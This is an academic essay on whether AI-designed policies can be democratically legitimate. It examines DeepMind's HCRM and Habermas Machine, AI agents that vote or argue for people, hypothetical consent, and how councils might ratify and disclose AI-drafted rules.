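A proposer's control over the outcome is also limited in practice. Feld, Grofman and Miller point out in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to move a series of votes towards the centre of opinion than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end up near the centre. Reaching an extreme benefits formula might take a long and peculiar sequence of ballots, which residents would notice.

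A program can win a single vote without such a sequence. If every policy loses to some other, a program that can search enough proposals can find one that beats any rival it is given. In a free vote, the division (60, 0, 40) loses to (0, 50, 50), which takes everything from the first person and gives more to the third, but it also loses to (70, 30, 0), which does the reverse. A single win is therefore weak evidence that a policy is the people's choice.

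### How much choice the participants had

HCRM does better than this worst case because its design guarantees equal shares to players with the same endowment and contribution. It therefore cannot arbitrarily single out a victim, which is how the coin examples work. Under that constraint, three people with nothing to distinguish them would have to split 100 coins equally. This counts in HCRM's favour under premise (4), although the rule can still treat the one rich player differently from the others.

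Koster and colleagues also had virtual players vote on every pairing of the rules they built from two adjustable parameters, and no other rule beat liberal egalitarian. There would have been no such stable winner if every rule had lost to some other rule. But the result covers only that family of rules, which does not include HCRM.

Nobody knows whether a further search would find a rule that beats HCRM. It is somewhat reassuring that the team's later system, which trained against copies of itself, arrived at a similar rule. A more direct test would be to keep HCRM fixed, train a new network to beat it, and let people vote between the two. HCRM's wins over several rivals are better evidence than a single win, but the researchers supplied all the rivals. Players could not nominate a rule of their own, such as one that guaranteed everyone two coins and then paid by contribution.

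Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments had more influence over their options, because their opinions and critiques went into the drafts. They still ranked only four statements, after the system had used predicted votes to remove the other twelve.

The counting method could make those four very similar. Suppose the sixteen drafts about the shopping street include five versions of a plan to remove half the parking, and one draft that keeps all the parking but slows the traffic. The Schulze method prevents near-copies from splitting the vote, but tends to rank them next to one another. If one of the five versions wins the simulated election, others may take the remaining three places, and the group would then never see the plan to slow the traffic.

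The designers recognize part of this problem in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* They note that people can feel poorly represented by the candidates even if the count is fair, and suggest that the candidates should on average reflect the mix of opinions in the group. They do not say how to choose the four candidates that people see. Multi-winner voting could do this, because it selects a set of options and can give different groups fair representation. Bachmann and colleagues recommend it for choosing the standards that an AI system must meet before anyone uses it.

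### The choices that nobody voted on

By the time anyone voted in either study, the researchers had made most of the decisions that shaped the vote.

| Decision | HCRM | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The researchers chose to study how to share a fund | A language model wrote most questions from the researchers' examples, and the researchers removed some |
| The sample | The researchers recruited online in the UK and US | The researchers recruited online in the UK, with outside help for the virtual assembly |
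| The goal | The researchers chose total predicted votes | The researchers chose predicted rankings of statements |
| The options | The researchers chose the rivals, using a tournament among virtual players to find the training opponent | The machine wrote sixteen drafts and cut them to four |
| The aggregation rule | The researchers chose a lottery weighted by votes | The researchers chose the Schulze method |
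| The stopping point | The researchers set ten rounds under each referee before the vote | The researchers allowed one round of critiques |

Palomo Hernández compares the choice of questions with Robert Dahl's criterion that the members of a democratic association must have the exclusive opportunity to decide what goes on its agenda. Participants in the mediation experiments had no such opportunity. The researchers' examples shaped what followed. These included whether people should read horoscopes and whether to "further" increase corporate taxes, a word that may suggest taxes have already gone up a lot. Palomo Hernández points out that the researchers could have asked about regulating large technology companies.

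He also argues that a model trained on what divided people in the past will keep returning to those topics. It may overlook a settled arrangement that people would like to challenge, such as a formula everyone has stopped arguing about.

This criticism is a little unfair to the experiments, since researchers nearly always choose the questions in a study, but it works better as a warning about public use. Palomo Hernández concedes that generating questions is not strictly part of the machine, and that a group could choose its own topic. The other decisions in the table would be harder to hand over. A group of five could decide to have another round of critiques, but few groups could make an informed choice between the Schulze method and its alternatives. The designers leave open who should train and deploy such a system.

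Bachmann and colleagues would open many of these choices to the people they affect. They recognize that some groups may deserve more weight than others at a given stage, and say that the weights should be decided democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advice. But then somebody has to decide who sits on the council and how it votes. The same problem arises with ordinary constitutions, since no country voted on the rules for its first vote. A city can still give residents equal access to a way of challenging the rules later.

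An approval process can also allow competing proposals. Romer and Rosenthal trace the proposer's power to "barriers to entry", which stop others from putting forward alternatives. They think the same problem may extend to popular initiatives like California's, because drafting a new alternative is expensive.

AI might make rival policies easier to design. Suppose the city published the virtual residents it used to design its benefits formula, and let any group with 500 signatures put a rival formula on the ballot. The tenants' union and a taxpayers' association could each run their own search with a different goal. If the city's formula then beat each rival in a separate vote, officials would have much better evidence that people preferred it. If every formula lost to at least one other, there would be no single popular choice, and the city would have to use a tie-breaking rule it had adopted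 in advance.

An open ballot would not give everyone equal control, because a well-funded association can run a longer search than a group of claimants. Human politics has this problem too. Ali and colleagues cite evidence that chairs of US congressional committees have disproportionate influence, and that interest groups give more money to legislators who control procedure.

### What protected the richer player

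Even a completely open agenda could produce a policy that sacrifices a few people to please the rest. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method may inherit the "tyranny of the majority" from other democratic methods. They consider the danger less serious in their game, where the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one, as the disadvantaged do in real income distributions.

The head player's ability to stop contributing limited what the majority could take, and it also made the rule trained with rational players fail. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, if everyone contributes everything, the fund grows to 35.2 coins. The tail players could divide all of it and get 11.7 each. But the head player would then keep her ten coins in the next round, shrinking the fund to 19.2 and leaving the tail players only 6.4 each. They do better by paying her at least the ten coins she could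 have kept, which leaves them up to 8.4 each.

The head player's protection came from her freedom to withdraw, not from the vote. If the contribution were a compulsory tax, the tail players could take the whole fund every round, and a system designed to win their votes would have no incentive to leave her anything.

That freedom also protects people only to the extent that others need what they bring. Suppose three players have ten coins each and a fourth has two. If the three divide the whole fund among themselves, each gets 17.1 coins while the fourth contributes and 16 once she stops. The most she can insist on is the two coins she started with. If the three paid her that to keep contributing, each would get 16.4 coins, only 0.4 more a round than without her.

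In the experiments by Koster and colleagues, whenever the endowments were unequal, one player was rich and the other three were poorer, so the results offer little evidence about how the method treats a poor minority. A vote on a benefits formula could easily involve one. If one resident in ten depends on a disability payment, the other nine might vote to cut it, and the claimant has no contribution to withhold. She could leave the city, but that might save the others money.

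The remedy that Koster and colleagues suggest is to add something to the cost function, the formula that training optimizes, much as laws often protect minorities. They do not say what to add. One option is a penalty for the largest loss that a policy imposes on anyone:

$$\text{score} = \text{predicted vote share} - \lambda \times \text{largest monthly loss}$$

Suppose formula A would win 70% of the vote but cost some claimants £150 a month, while formula B would win 62% and cost nobody more than £20. If $\lambda$ is 0.05 percentage points per pound, A scores 62.5 and B scores 61, so the system chooses A. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, A scores 55 and B scores 60, so it chooses B. By setting $\lambda$, the designers would decide how much the majority may take from the claimants. They would again be choosing between values, which the democratic objective was supposed to spare them.

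A constitution, by contrast, can forbid cutting anyone's income below a certain level, however popular the cut would be, and a claimant can ask a court to enforce that limit. A city could offer similar protection by having an elected legislature set a minimum income and letting the AI search for a popular formula only among those that keep everyone at or above it. The minimum might still be unfair, but claimants would know who chose it and whom to hold responsible.

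### Extra weight for dissent

The Habermas Machine, by contrast, gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight when it revised its statements after participants' critiques. On the shopping street, if four residents want fewer parking spaces and the shopkeeper objects, the revised statement may move further towards her view than her one-fifth share of the group would justify.

There is a good argument for that. The four have already got most of what they wanted, while the shopkeeper may lose customers, and her critique may contain a fact the others missed. The machine also gave the extra weight in a draft the group could reject, so the majority kept control of the outcome.

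But nobody authorized the weighting. The researchers did not set it in advance but found it when they analysed the statements, and the participants did not know about it when they chose between the two drafts. A city charter that requires a two-thirds majority also gives a minority extra power, but residents can read the charter and campaign to change it. This difference is important under Christiano's account, which requires a procedure to treat people publicly as equals. The four residents could reasonably complain if they learned afterwards that one neighbour's views had counted for more than theirs.

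The designers of the machine think that adjusting how it combines rankings could deliberately amplify minority voices, and they call this a "transparent lever". A deliberate weighting is better than an accidental one because a city could publish it. The city would still have to decide which minorities to amplify and by how much, since the shopkeeper who fears for her business and a resident who objects to cyclists on principle are each in a minority.

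Extra weight for dissenters would also reward people for objecting. A resident who mildly dislikes the draft would have a reason to write a furious critique. The machine treats participants' reports as sincere, but its designers acknowledge that some people may learn to manipulate it with repeated use.

Bachmann and colleagues describe standards from voting theory that conflict here. One is anonymity, which requires a procedure to treat all voters alike. The researchers are not sure this is appropriate when a decision affects some people far more than others. Another is the majority criterion, which requires the option that most people rank first to win, so a minority cannot be given enough weight to overturn that choice.

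Fairness over time conflicts with the majority criterion but is easier to reconcile with anonymity. If the same 60% of residents outvote the same 40% on ten separate decisions, each vote respects the majority, but the minority loses all ten. A proportional standard would let a group with 40% of the people influence at least four of the decisions. The majority would then sometimes have to give way, which the majority criterion forbids. But the city could apply the standard without favouring any named group, by giving more weight in later decisions to whoever had lost the earlier ones. The city would have to record who had lost, which is difficult with a secret ballot but not with a system that predicts how each resident would vote.

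## Predicted votes in place of cast votes

Premise (5) requires that the approval came from people themselves, not from a model. Both DeepMind systems ran large numbers of simulated elections, and people voted only at the end. If the predictions were good enough, a city might question whether to pay for a human vote at all. It could interview residents about benefits once, train a model on their answers, and count the model's predictions as their votes on every later change to the formula.

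The predictions behind HCRM were not very accurate, because the virtual players' votes did not indicate that it would lose to the liberal egalitarian rule in the most unequal game. But models have improved a great deal since 2022, so the case for real votes should not depend on predictions being inaccurate.

### An accurate predictor with the wrong result

Suppose 480 of 1,000 residents support a new benefits formula and 520 oppose it. A model predicts how each of them would vote. It counts 5% of the supporters (24 people) as opponents and 10% of the opponents (52 people) as supporters, perhaps because opponents tend to put their objections politely. The model predicts 92.4% of the votes correctly, but its total in favour is 480 − 24 + 52 = 508, so the formula passes.

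More generally, if a share $s$ of people support a policy, and the model misreads a fraction $a$ of supporters and $b$ of opponents, the predicted share is

$$\hat{s} = s(1-a) + (1-s)\,b$$

With these error rates, the model predicts a majority whenever true support is above about 47.1%. If it misclassified supporters and opponents at the same rate, its errors would narrow the margin but would not, on average, change the winner. The difference between the two error rates reverses the result, and the overall accuracy of 92.4% does not show that difference. A system that searches for the formula with the most predicted votes will make this problem worse, because it will tend to pick formulas whose opponents the model misclassifies as supporters.

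A statistician who knew both error rates could recover the true 48% from the predicted result, since (0.508 − 0.10)/0.85 = 0.48. But she could learn the rates only from real votes, and they might differ for the next formula. To estimate the result from a random sample alone, with a margin of error of two percentage points, officials would need to ask about 710 of the 1,000 residents how they would vote. If they used the sample to correct the model's predictions, about 420 would be enough. Even with the model, officials would still have to ask a large part of the population in a close contest.

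### Agents that speak for people

Some researchers have gone beyond predicting votes and had a model write or argue in a person's place. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) replaced the step of the Habermas Machine's procedure in which participants critique the first group statement. Using data from 2,290 people in the UK, they fine-tuned language models to write the critique a participant would have written. The researchers were all from Google DeepMind, and several had helped design the machine.

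The model is given the question, the draft statement, the participant's opinion and what she wrote about other questions. Her answers to those other questions helped much more than demographic details such as her age and income. In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The fine-tuned model with 30 billion parameters wrote a critique with the same reservation, while the one with 1 billion simply agreed with the draft.

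A good representative does not have to use the same words as the person. Jarrett and colleagues judge it by whether the procedure produces equally good outcomes when the model takes the person's place. Their measure is

$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\;\mathcal{L}\big(\mathbb{E}[Q(\omega)],\;\mathbb{E}[Q(\tilde{\omega})]\big)$$

Here $\omega$ is the outcome with the real person and $\tilde{\omega}$ the outcome with the model. $Q$ gives the participants' payoffs, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two averages. The maximum is over the procedures $\tau$ and payoff functions under consideration, so zero is a perfect score.

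When critiques from the fine-tuned models replaced one or all of the original critiques, the payoffs from the final statement changed little or not at all. Models without fine-tuning did clearly worse. But another model estimated these payoffs, and a larger language model made the remaining comparisons. No participant said whether a critique represented their views, although the researchers acknowledge that human endorsement is the strongest basis for judging a representative.

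When the researchers replaced only one person's critique, even the poorer models produced similar final statements, probably because the mediator disregards outlying critiques. A lone dissenter's representative could therefore misstate her objection completely and still count as faithful by this measure, since the procedure would have ignored her objection anyway. Tessler and colleagues found that revised statements gave minorities extra weight on average, but some individual critics may still have had no effect.

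*Habermolt*, a public website, gives its agents much more to do. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. At intervals she chooses, it looks through the open discussions and joins those it judges it has enough information about. It then writes an opinion on her behalf, ranks the candidate statements and sometimes adds one of its own. She can correct any of this later, and the site then recounts the rankings, but she may not know that most discussions took place.

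The developers tested fidelity indirectly, by checking whether opinions in the same discussion were suspiciously alike. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, where identical texts score 1. Opinions written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649, though there were only 33 of them. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. The similarity most likely came from the language model's own habits, but people who really agree would also produce similar opinions.

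If the habits cause the errors, adding more delegates will not cancel them out. The Condorcet jury theorem assumes independent voters, but a thousand agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake. For a similar reason, Lazar and Manuali doubt that AI proxies would be as cognitively diverse as the people they represent.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked people how they felt about being represented by an AI agent. The agent interviews a person, then discusses with other agents how to divide a budget among four priorities. For AI and privacy, for example, the priorities include limiting government surveillance and paying people for their data. A separate AI system drafts the budget and revises it after each round of discussion.

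The researchers chose budgets because earlier agents had agreed too easily. When the task was to write a policy statement, every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. A budget forces a conflict, since more money for one priority means less for another.

In the main experiment, 746 people in the US tried three processes. Their satisfaction averaged 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. They generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately, and they rated the agent process about as fair as taking part directly, although one felt that their agent "was steamrolled".

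Anthis and colleagues report that, on one questionnaire, agents recovered 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI system and direct participation. Their effect sizes for other satisfaction measures imply about 58% when people compared the processes side by side, and 40% for ratings made during the process. Direct participation was also unusual, because each person was alone with four AI agents. People split evenly when asked to compare representation by an agent with a discussion among humans.

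To find out what gives an agent influence, the researchers also ran thousands of discussions in which agents represented simulated people. They scored each final budget by its overlap with the one the simulated person wanted, from 0 for no overlap to 100 for a perfect match. In 6,000 discussions among agents that all used Google's Gemini models, the average score was 75.0. Budgets from groups in which the person had no agent scored 68.8, so having an agent raised the score by about six points. Telling the agent to cooperate very little, rather than a great deal, raised it by about another three. Agents that wrote longer messages or spoke later in the round also gained influence.

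This is a problem for equality as well as fidelity. A ballot gives stubborn and easy-going residents one vote each, but a discussion between their agents may favour whoever gave the tougher instructions.

### Agreement that nobody gave

Suppose the technical problems are solved and a model correctly predicts that a resident would have voted for the formula. Her consent is still only hypothetical, because she has not voted for the formula or otherwise agreed to it.

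Ronald Dworkin (1973), in *The Original Position*, made the classic objection to treating hypothetical agreement as actual agreement. Rawls had asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own talents, tastes or ambitions. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract.

He imagines owning a painting without knowing its value. On Monday he would have sold it for $100, but nobody asked. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have agreed on Monday. In another example, two poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One says that the other would have agreed in advance to throw in the hand. This amounts to saying that throwing it in is fair, and the hypothetical agreement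 adds nothing to that argument. Likewise, if residents would vote for the formula because it protects poor families, officials can appeal to that protection directly. The prediction gives them no further reason to impose the formula.

Defenders of predicted votes can reasonably reply that the model predicts the choice of an actual resident with her actual opinions, whereas Rawls's choosers lack knowledge that real people have. Dworkin accepts that this kind of prediction can help justify a decision, as when a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding and has every reason to think he would consent to a transfusion. The man is inclined to consent at the time, so he loses nothing by not being asked.

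But the doctor relies on a prediction because he cannot ask the patient. If the patient were awake, the doctor would have to ask him, even if he were sure of the answer. A city can ask its residents, at some expense. Its predictions may also be out of date. If the model relies on an interview from March and the resident's rent went up in June, using her predicted vote in October is closer to the painting case than to the case of the unconscious man.

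Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, defends hypothetical consent theories against Dworkin's objection. She argues that the objection does not apply to most moral principles, since few people think a duty not to harm others depends on having agreed to it. She thinks it also fails against political theories, on one understanding of how legitimacy relates to obligation.

Her defence does little to support predicted votes. The theories she has in mind are about what idealized people would choose in idealized circumstances, and the idealization is meant to remove irrelevant influences from the decision. A vote predictor, by contrast, is meant to reproduce what real people would do, including their prejudices and mistakes. A predicted vote therefore has neither the force of a real agreement nor a claim to be what reasonable people would accept.

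Stark also counts a conditional promise as actual consent, which helps *Habermolt*. Someone who promises to drive a friend to the airport if the friend's car is still being repaired has consented, even though the situation may never arise. A user who tells an agent to take part in future discussions has also made a real choice, like a shareholder who appoints a proxy. Her delegation partly satisfies premise (5), though she has not approved the particular statements her agent ranks first. A resident whose vote the city predicts without asking her has not delegated anything.

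### What casting a vote adds

Voting can change what people are entitled to do, as marriage vows do. A registrar may be certain that a couple will say yes, but they are not married until they say it. Lazar and Manuali count authorization among the main values of democracy, because citizens' equal control over decisions is part of what entitles officials to act on their behalf. A council that has only a model's prediction of 60% support therefore lacks residents' authorization, even if the prediction is right.

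A voter can also stay at home, spoil her ballot, or vote against the formula when everyone expected her to support it. A model that supplies a vote for every resident removes the option of not taking part, unless its designers restore it.

The user may also have changed her mind. Anthis and colleagues asked participants for their preferred budget before and after each process. Their preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them. Some of this change is probably noise, since few people would divide a budget exactly the same way twice. But an agent that argues from an earlier interview can end up defending a position its user no longer holds.

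Lazar and Manuali criticize such systems for treating preferences as static. They think repeated rounds could partly solve this, but a person would still miss the chance to change her views by dealing directly with people who disagree. A perfect predictor might foresee how such an encounter would change her mind and predict her vote correctly, but she would still not have had the encounter.

Casting a vote also makes the voter answerable for it. Suppose a resident votes to cut a disability payment and her neighbour, who depends on it, asks her why. The secret ballot lets her stay silent, but she knows how she voted. If a model had voted on her behalf, she could truthfully say she never decided anything, and the model could not answer to the neighbour in her place. Jarrett and colleagues say they built their representatives for simulation and do not advocate using them as substitutes for human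 accountability.

### People who never vote

The strongest argument for predicted votes is that ordinary voting leaves many people out. In the imaginary city, 15,000 of the 25,000 adults did not vote on the benefits formula. Anthis and colleagues point to low turnout, the limited time people have to research technical questions, and the thousands of laws that legislatures pass. They suggest that agents could also discuss material that a government could not show the public. Lazar and Manuali, who are generally sceptical, concede that politicians often represent voters badly and that AI proxies could surely be made to follow people's preferences more faithfully.

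Without a predicted vote, a resident who does not take part has no vote at all. If a model suggests that most of the 15,000 oppose the formula, officials have good reason to check whether they do before going ahead. But officials should not count a resident's predicted support as a vote. If she stays silent, she can still say she never agreed, but if the city records her as a supporter, it can answer her complaint by citing an agreement she never gave.

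Users' limited attention also makes agents hard to supervise. *Habermolt* sends each user a weekly email about the agent action that a language model rates most likely to misrepresent them. Even so, only 8 of the 91 users whose site-run agents had submitted opinions ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may not have looked. When users corrected their agent's notes, the opinions it had already submitted in other discussions did not change. The developers warn that agents could distort collective outcomes while "creating the appearance of broad participation".

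Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it. For example, an agent could fill in a draft ballot from the resident's interview and explain its choices, and the city would count the ballot only after she confirmed it. This would save her time and satisfy premise (5), provided she read the draft. The city could test whether residents read their drafts by running a trial, putting deliberate mistakes into some drafts and counting how many residents corrected them.

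## From approved proposal to binding policy

Premise (6) requires that the people who approved a policy had the right to make it binding, and that they can withdraw their approval. A residents' association that votes forty to three to close its road to through traffic does not meet the first condition, because only the highways authority can order the closure. The vote may be an excellent reason for the order, but the road stays open until the authority signs it.

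The imaginary city's benefits formula won its ballot by 6,000 votes to 4,000, but the count alone does not make the formula binding. Its legal force also depends on the city's charter. If the charter lets residents make such rules by ballot, the formula is now binding. If ballots are only advisory, the law does not change until the council acts, and the council's vote is what binds the 4,000 residents who voted against it.

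### Designing a policy and enacting it

Koster and colleagues offer a way to develop policies, "not a recipe for deploying AI in the public sphere", and would leave implementation to elected representatives.

This is a sensible limit, but it leaves out the decision to adopt the policy. A transport department may design a parking scheme and paint the lines, but somebody has to adopt the scheme in between. If councillors adopt whatever the AI proposes because they have no time to examine it, elected people still sign and carry out everything, but the AI's designers have in effect made the policy. Premise (6) therefore needs more than a human signature. The council must be free to refuse the proposal and know enough about it to have grounds for refusing.

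The designers of the Habermas Machine also treat its outputs as proposals. Their paper *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests that an AI mediator could put forward plans that no participant had raised. Suppose five residents argue about parking, and the machine proposes a charge for driving into the centre. They might rate the idea highly at first sight, but none of them has yet argued for or against it. Their ratings would be a good reason to discuss the charge, but not enough to justify imposing it.

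The designers say that parties negotiating legislation or treaties would have to agree beforehand to use AI, and might leave the high-stakes details to existing methods. They think some of the most practical uses are in smaller bodies, such as school boards and neighbourhood associations. These bodies usually have rules about who may adopt a text, so they could vote on a machine-written draft as they would on any other.

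The designers leave open whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real, and whether trust in the machine could survive a political fight over it. Their experiments could not answer either question, because nothing participants endorsed took effect.

A designer's disclaimer also does not restrain anyone who uses the system. A council could take a statement that 200 people had endorsed and pass it the same evening. Only the council's own rules could protect against that.

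### What the people who ratify need to know

Players in the investment game did not know who or what set their payouts, but people who used the mediator knew that an algorithm wrote the statements. Hiding this information from players was good experimental practice because it kept their opinions of AI from influencing how they judged the payouts. Such secrecy is harder to defend when a public body is making law.

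In 2023, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to draft an ordinance that would stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. He put the draft to his 35 colleagues unchanged, without telling them that ChatGPT had written it. The council passed it unanimously, and he revealed its origin only after it had become law.

The vote probably authorized the ordinance. The councillors had the power to pass it, and they could read all of it and understand from the wording what it would do. Legislators often vote on texts written by clerks, lawyers or campaign groups, and a law remains valid even if someone later discovers that a trainee drafted it.

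His colleagues still had a legitimate complaint, because he did not tell them that a chatbot wrote the bill. A councillor who cannot study every bill relies partly on its sponsor having thought it through. If the others had known, they might have checked this one for an invented legal reference or a clash with an existing law.

A benefits formula that is a neural network is a harder case, because people can't tell what it does by reading it. Suppose a rule like HCRM comes before the council as "a formula that rewards people for contributing what they can". The description is fair, but councillors could vote for the rule without learning that it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than half of what they can. It would be hard to argue that they had authorized that part.

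To ratify such a formula properly, councillors need to know what it pays in a wide range of cases, what its designers trained it to maximize, and whose behaviour they trained it on. If they trained it to win votes, councillors should check whether it disadvantages people who cannot vote, such as children. If they trained it on the behaviour of online players in Britain and America, councillors should ask whether local claimants would respond similarly. These facts are more useful than knowing only that an AI was involved.

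### Whether disclosure costs support

The Porto Alegre councillor defended not disclosing that AI wrote the ordinance by saying his colleagues might have rejected it for that reason alone. Survey experiments suggest that people view decisions less favorably when AI makes them, but that this effect is much smaller when elected officials have the final say.

In an online experiment in April 2019, 572 members of a German survey panel read one of three accounts of how the European Union sets its annual budget. In the first, politicians decided, as they do in reality. In the second, an AI system decided alone. In the third, an AI system suggested a budget and politicians passed it. Everyone saw the same chart of spending, so the accounts differed only in who decided. The table shows how ratings on five-point scales differed from those for the first account.

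| What people rated | AI decides alone | AI suggests, politicians pass |
|---|---|---|
| Whether citizens have a say | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Whether the process is fair and appropriate | −0.35 | No reliable difference |
| Whether the budget would achieve its goals | −0.22 | No reliable difference |
| Whether they accept the decision | −0.35 | No reliable difference |

When politicians ratified the AI's proposals, ratings of fairness and acceptance were not measurably lower than when politicians decided alone. Ratification did not fully restore people's sense that citizens have a say, although that rating was only 1.90 out of 5 even without the AI. People may have felt that politicians who start from a machine's suggestion are even harder to influence.

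These respondents were volunteers, and about 59% had a university-level education, so they do not represent Germany's population. The AI in the experiment supposedly worked from "all available data", and respondents were not told of any citizen vote on its proposals. People might feel they had more of a say in a formula that had won a ballot.

The German study of 1,850 people, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025), was larger and more representative, and it found a smaller penalty for using AI to run discussions. Each respondent read about six tasks, such as summarizing contributions or checking facts, with three randomly assigned to AI and three to people. AI lowered willingness to take part by 0.30 points and expected quality, which included fairness and trust, by 0.29 points. These effects are about 0.15 and 0.22 of a standard deviation,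 which is small compared with the differences among respondents.

The penalty to willingness varies widely with people's worry about AI risks. For someone whose other attitudes are average, the estimated penalty is 0.04 points if their worry is two points below average and 0.56 if it is two points above. Respondents were especially hesitant about letting AI summarize arguments and combine opinions, as the Habermas Machine does. They had little objection to AI fact-checking, though Jungherr and Rauchfleisch consider AI less suited to that task.

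Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that people who had tried the AI might be more favourable, but point out that most people invited to a real assembly will not have tried it either.

People may also accept a decision more readily if they learn why others wanted it. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026), an AI interviewer collected people's experiences of policy issues, and an interactive display showed those experiences next to the predicted support for a policy. All 181 participants in the experiment faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Using the display still increased their trust, their understanding of other people's views and their sense that the decision was legitimate.

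This could help the 4,000 residents who lost the ballot, since a taxpayer who opposed the formula might view it more favourably after reading how a neighbour lived on the old one. But the display raised perceived legitimacy without giving participants more of what they wanted, so a city could use the same method to make people accept a bad formula, just by selecting moving stories from the winners and leaving out the people who would lose their homes. Premise (3) would then fail, even if the stories were sincere.

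All these experiments measure descriptive legitimacy, or whether people believe a decision is legitimate. Disclosure can weaken that belief and still strengthen the decision's actual claim to legitimacy, because it lets people approve with more knowledge. If support for the formula falls from 60% to 52% when residents learn how the AI designed it, the council should rely on the 52%, because the other eight points depended on residents not knowing.

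### How people behave under a rule they chose

A vote can also change what people do after a rule takes effect. In an experiment published in 2010 by the economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman, participants played a game in which, as in the public goods game, each player gained by not cooperating. The players then voted on a policy that would make it less profitable to take advantage of a cooperative partner.

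A computer determined at random whether a group's vote would count. If it didn't, the computer chose whether to apply the policy. The players learned which had happened. The same policy increased cooperation more when it was put in place by the group's vote than when it was put in place by the computer.

The random step matters because people who vote for such a policy may already be more cooperative. The economists compared players who had voted the same way, so they could separate the effect of choosing the policy from the effect of existing differences between voters.

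If the effect carries over to public policy, a ballot on the benefits formula might make residents report their incomes more honestly, which would be a practical reason to hold one. It would not make the formula rightful, since people might also comply more willingly with an unjust rule if they had voted for it. The result is also only indirect evidence of descriptive legitimacy. Players may have cooperated because they learned from the vote that others meant to cooperate, without having any view about whether they were obliged to obey the policy.

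The published HCRM results do not show whether AI-designed rules benefit in the same way. Players tried both referees before voting, so they had chosen neither. The last four rounds did depend on their votes, but Koster and colleagues left them out of their analysis. If voting does raise contributions, simulations trained on people playing under imposed rules will underestimate how well a rule performs when voters have adopted it. They may also overestimate how well a rule would perform if a council imposed it after voters had rejected it.

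### How much power to hand over

Several arrangements lie between a purely advisory vote and complete control by residents. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into six "democracy levels" by how much of a decision an authority hands over to a democratic process. Michiel Bakker, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the Habermas Machine. The levels were meant for AI companies and regulators, and the right-hand column of the table applies them to the benefits formula.

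| Level | Role of the democratic process | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The council adopts a formula by itself |
| 1 | It informs the authority | The council holds a ballot and considers the result |
| 2 | Its decision takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance | The winning formula takes effect unless it exceeds a published budget |
| 3 | Its decision binds the authority, if feasible | The council must apply the winning formula |
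| 4 | A binding process starts automatically when a set condition is met | A new ballot follows whenever unemployment passes 8% |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes happen | Residents' bodies, which check one another, control the timing and rules of ballots |

A city council does not quite fit the framework's idea of an authority that decides without checks, because it answers to voters and courts. The levels still help identify when an authority promises residents more power than it gives them, as when officials say "you decide" and then hold a level 1 ballot, which is only advisory.

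Ovadya and colleagues apply the levels to two technology companies. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and judge principles for an AI model. Ovadya and colleagues place this at level 1 because Anthropic kept control over how to use the results. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about individual posts, and these rulings are at level 4 because they bind Meta. The board's broader policy advice is at level 1 because it is not binding. The board was not designed to represent the public, so a high level shows that a company has given up power, but not necessarily to the public.

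Moving up a level can also do harm if it commits an authority to a badly made decision. Ovadya and colleagues therefore ask how good the process is, whether the authority can bind itself to the result, and whether the public knows about the process, accepts it and can hold someone to account. They put these questions into a form called a system card and include a partly completed one for the Habermas Machine.

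According to the card, the machine's rounds of critique encourage people to think beyond their first opinions. But the machine does not inform participants or ensure that they represent the public. A person with a very extreme opinion might influence the model more than others, and the machine has few safeguards against groups who coordinate their answers. Outsiders can understand the final statement but must largely trust the researchers about how the machine produced it. The statement also does not show who favoured or opposed each part.

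The card covers only the quality of the process and leaves unanswered whether an authority could bind itself to the result or whether the public would accept it. That omission is reasonable for a research system that no authority has adopted, but premise (6) depends on those answers. A good drafting process does not prove that a council may enforce the draft.

The card also notes that the machine's statements are not policy documents that anyone could implement directly. Suppose a group endorses "fewer parking spaces and a protected cycle lane". Somebody still has to decide how many spaces to remove, when the restrictions apply and how much to fine drivers. The shopkeeper might have accepted losing five spaces but not fifteen, and her endorsement does not authorize either number.

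### Safeguards and their costs

A duty to explain the policy would help with premise (2), because people could judge the policy by its reasons and effects, and with premise (6), because they would know what they were making binding. But the duty can limit the design, since a rule without memory, like HCRM, is easier to understand but cannot take account of a person's past. Koster and colleagues also warn that some AI-designed rules may be impossible to put into words, and that people's behaviour may depend on which description they receive.

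People therefore have a reason to fight over the description. A city that writes its own explanation can show a pensioner who gains £40 a month and leave out a carer who loses £90. The city could reduce this problem by letting the formula's opponents choose half the worked examples, though the leaflet would be longer and fewer people might read it.

Independent sources of rival options, such as the tenants' union, would weaken the council's agenda control and so help with premise (4). Someone also has to run the ballot or assembly. Ovadya and colleagues separate that job from the authority's power over the decision, and would often give the job to an outside organization, as a city might buy an election system from a vendor. They argue that this can help prevent fraud and spread good methods.

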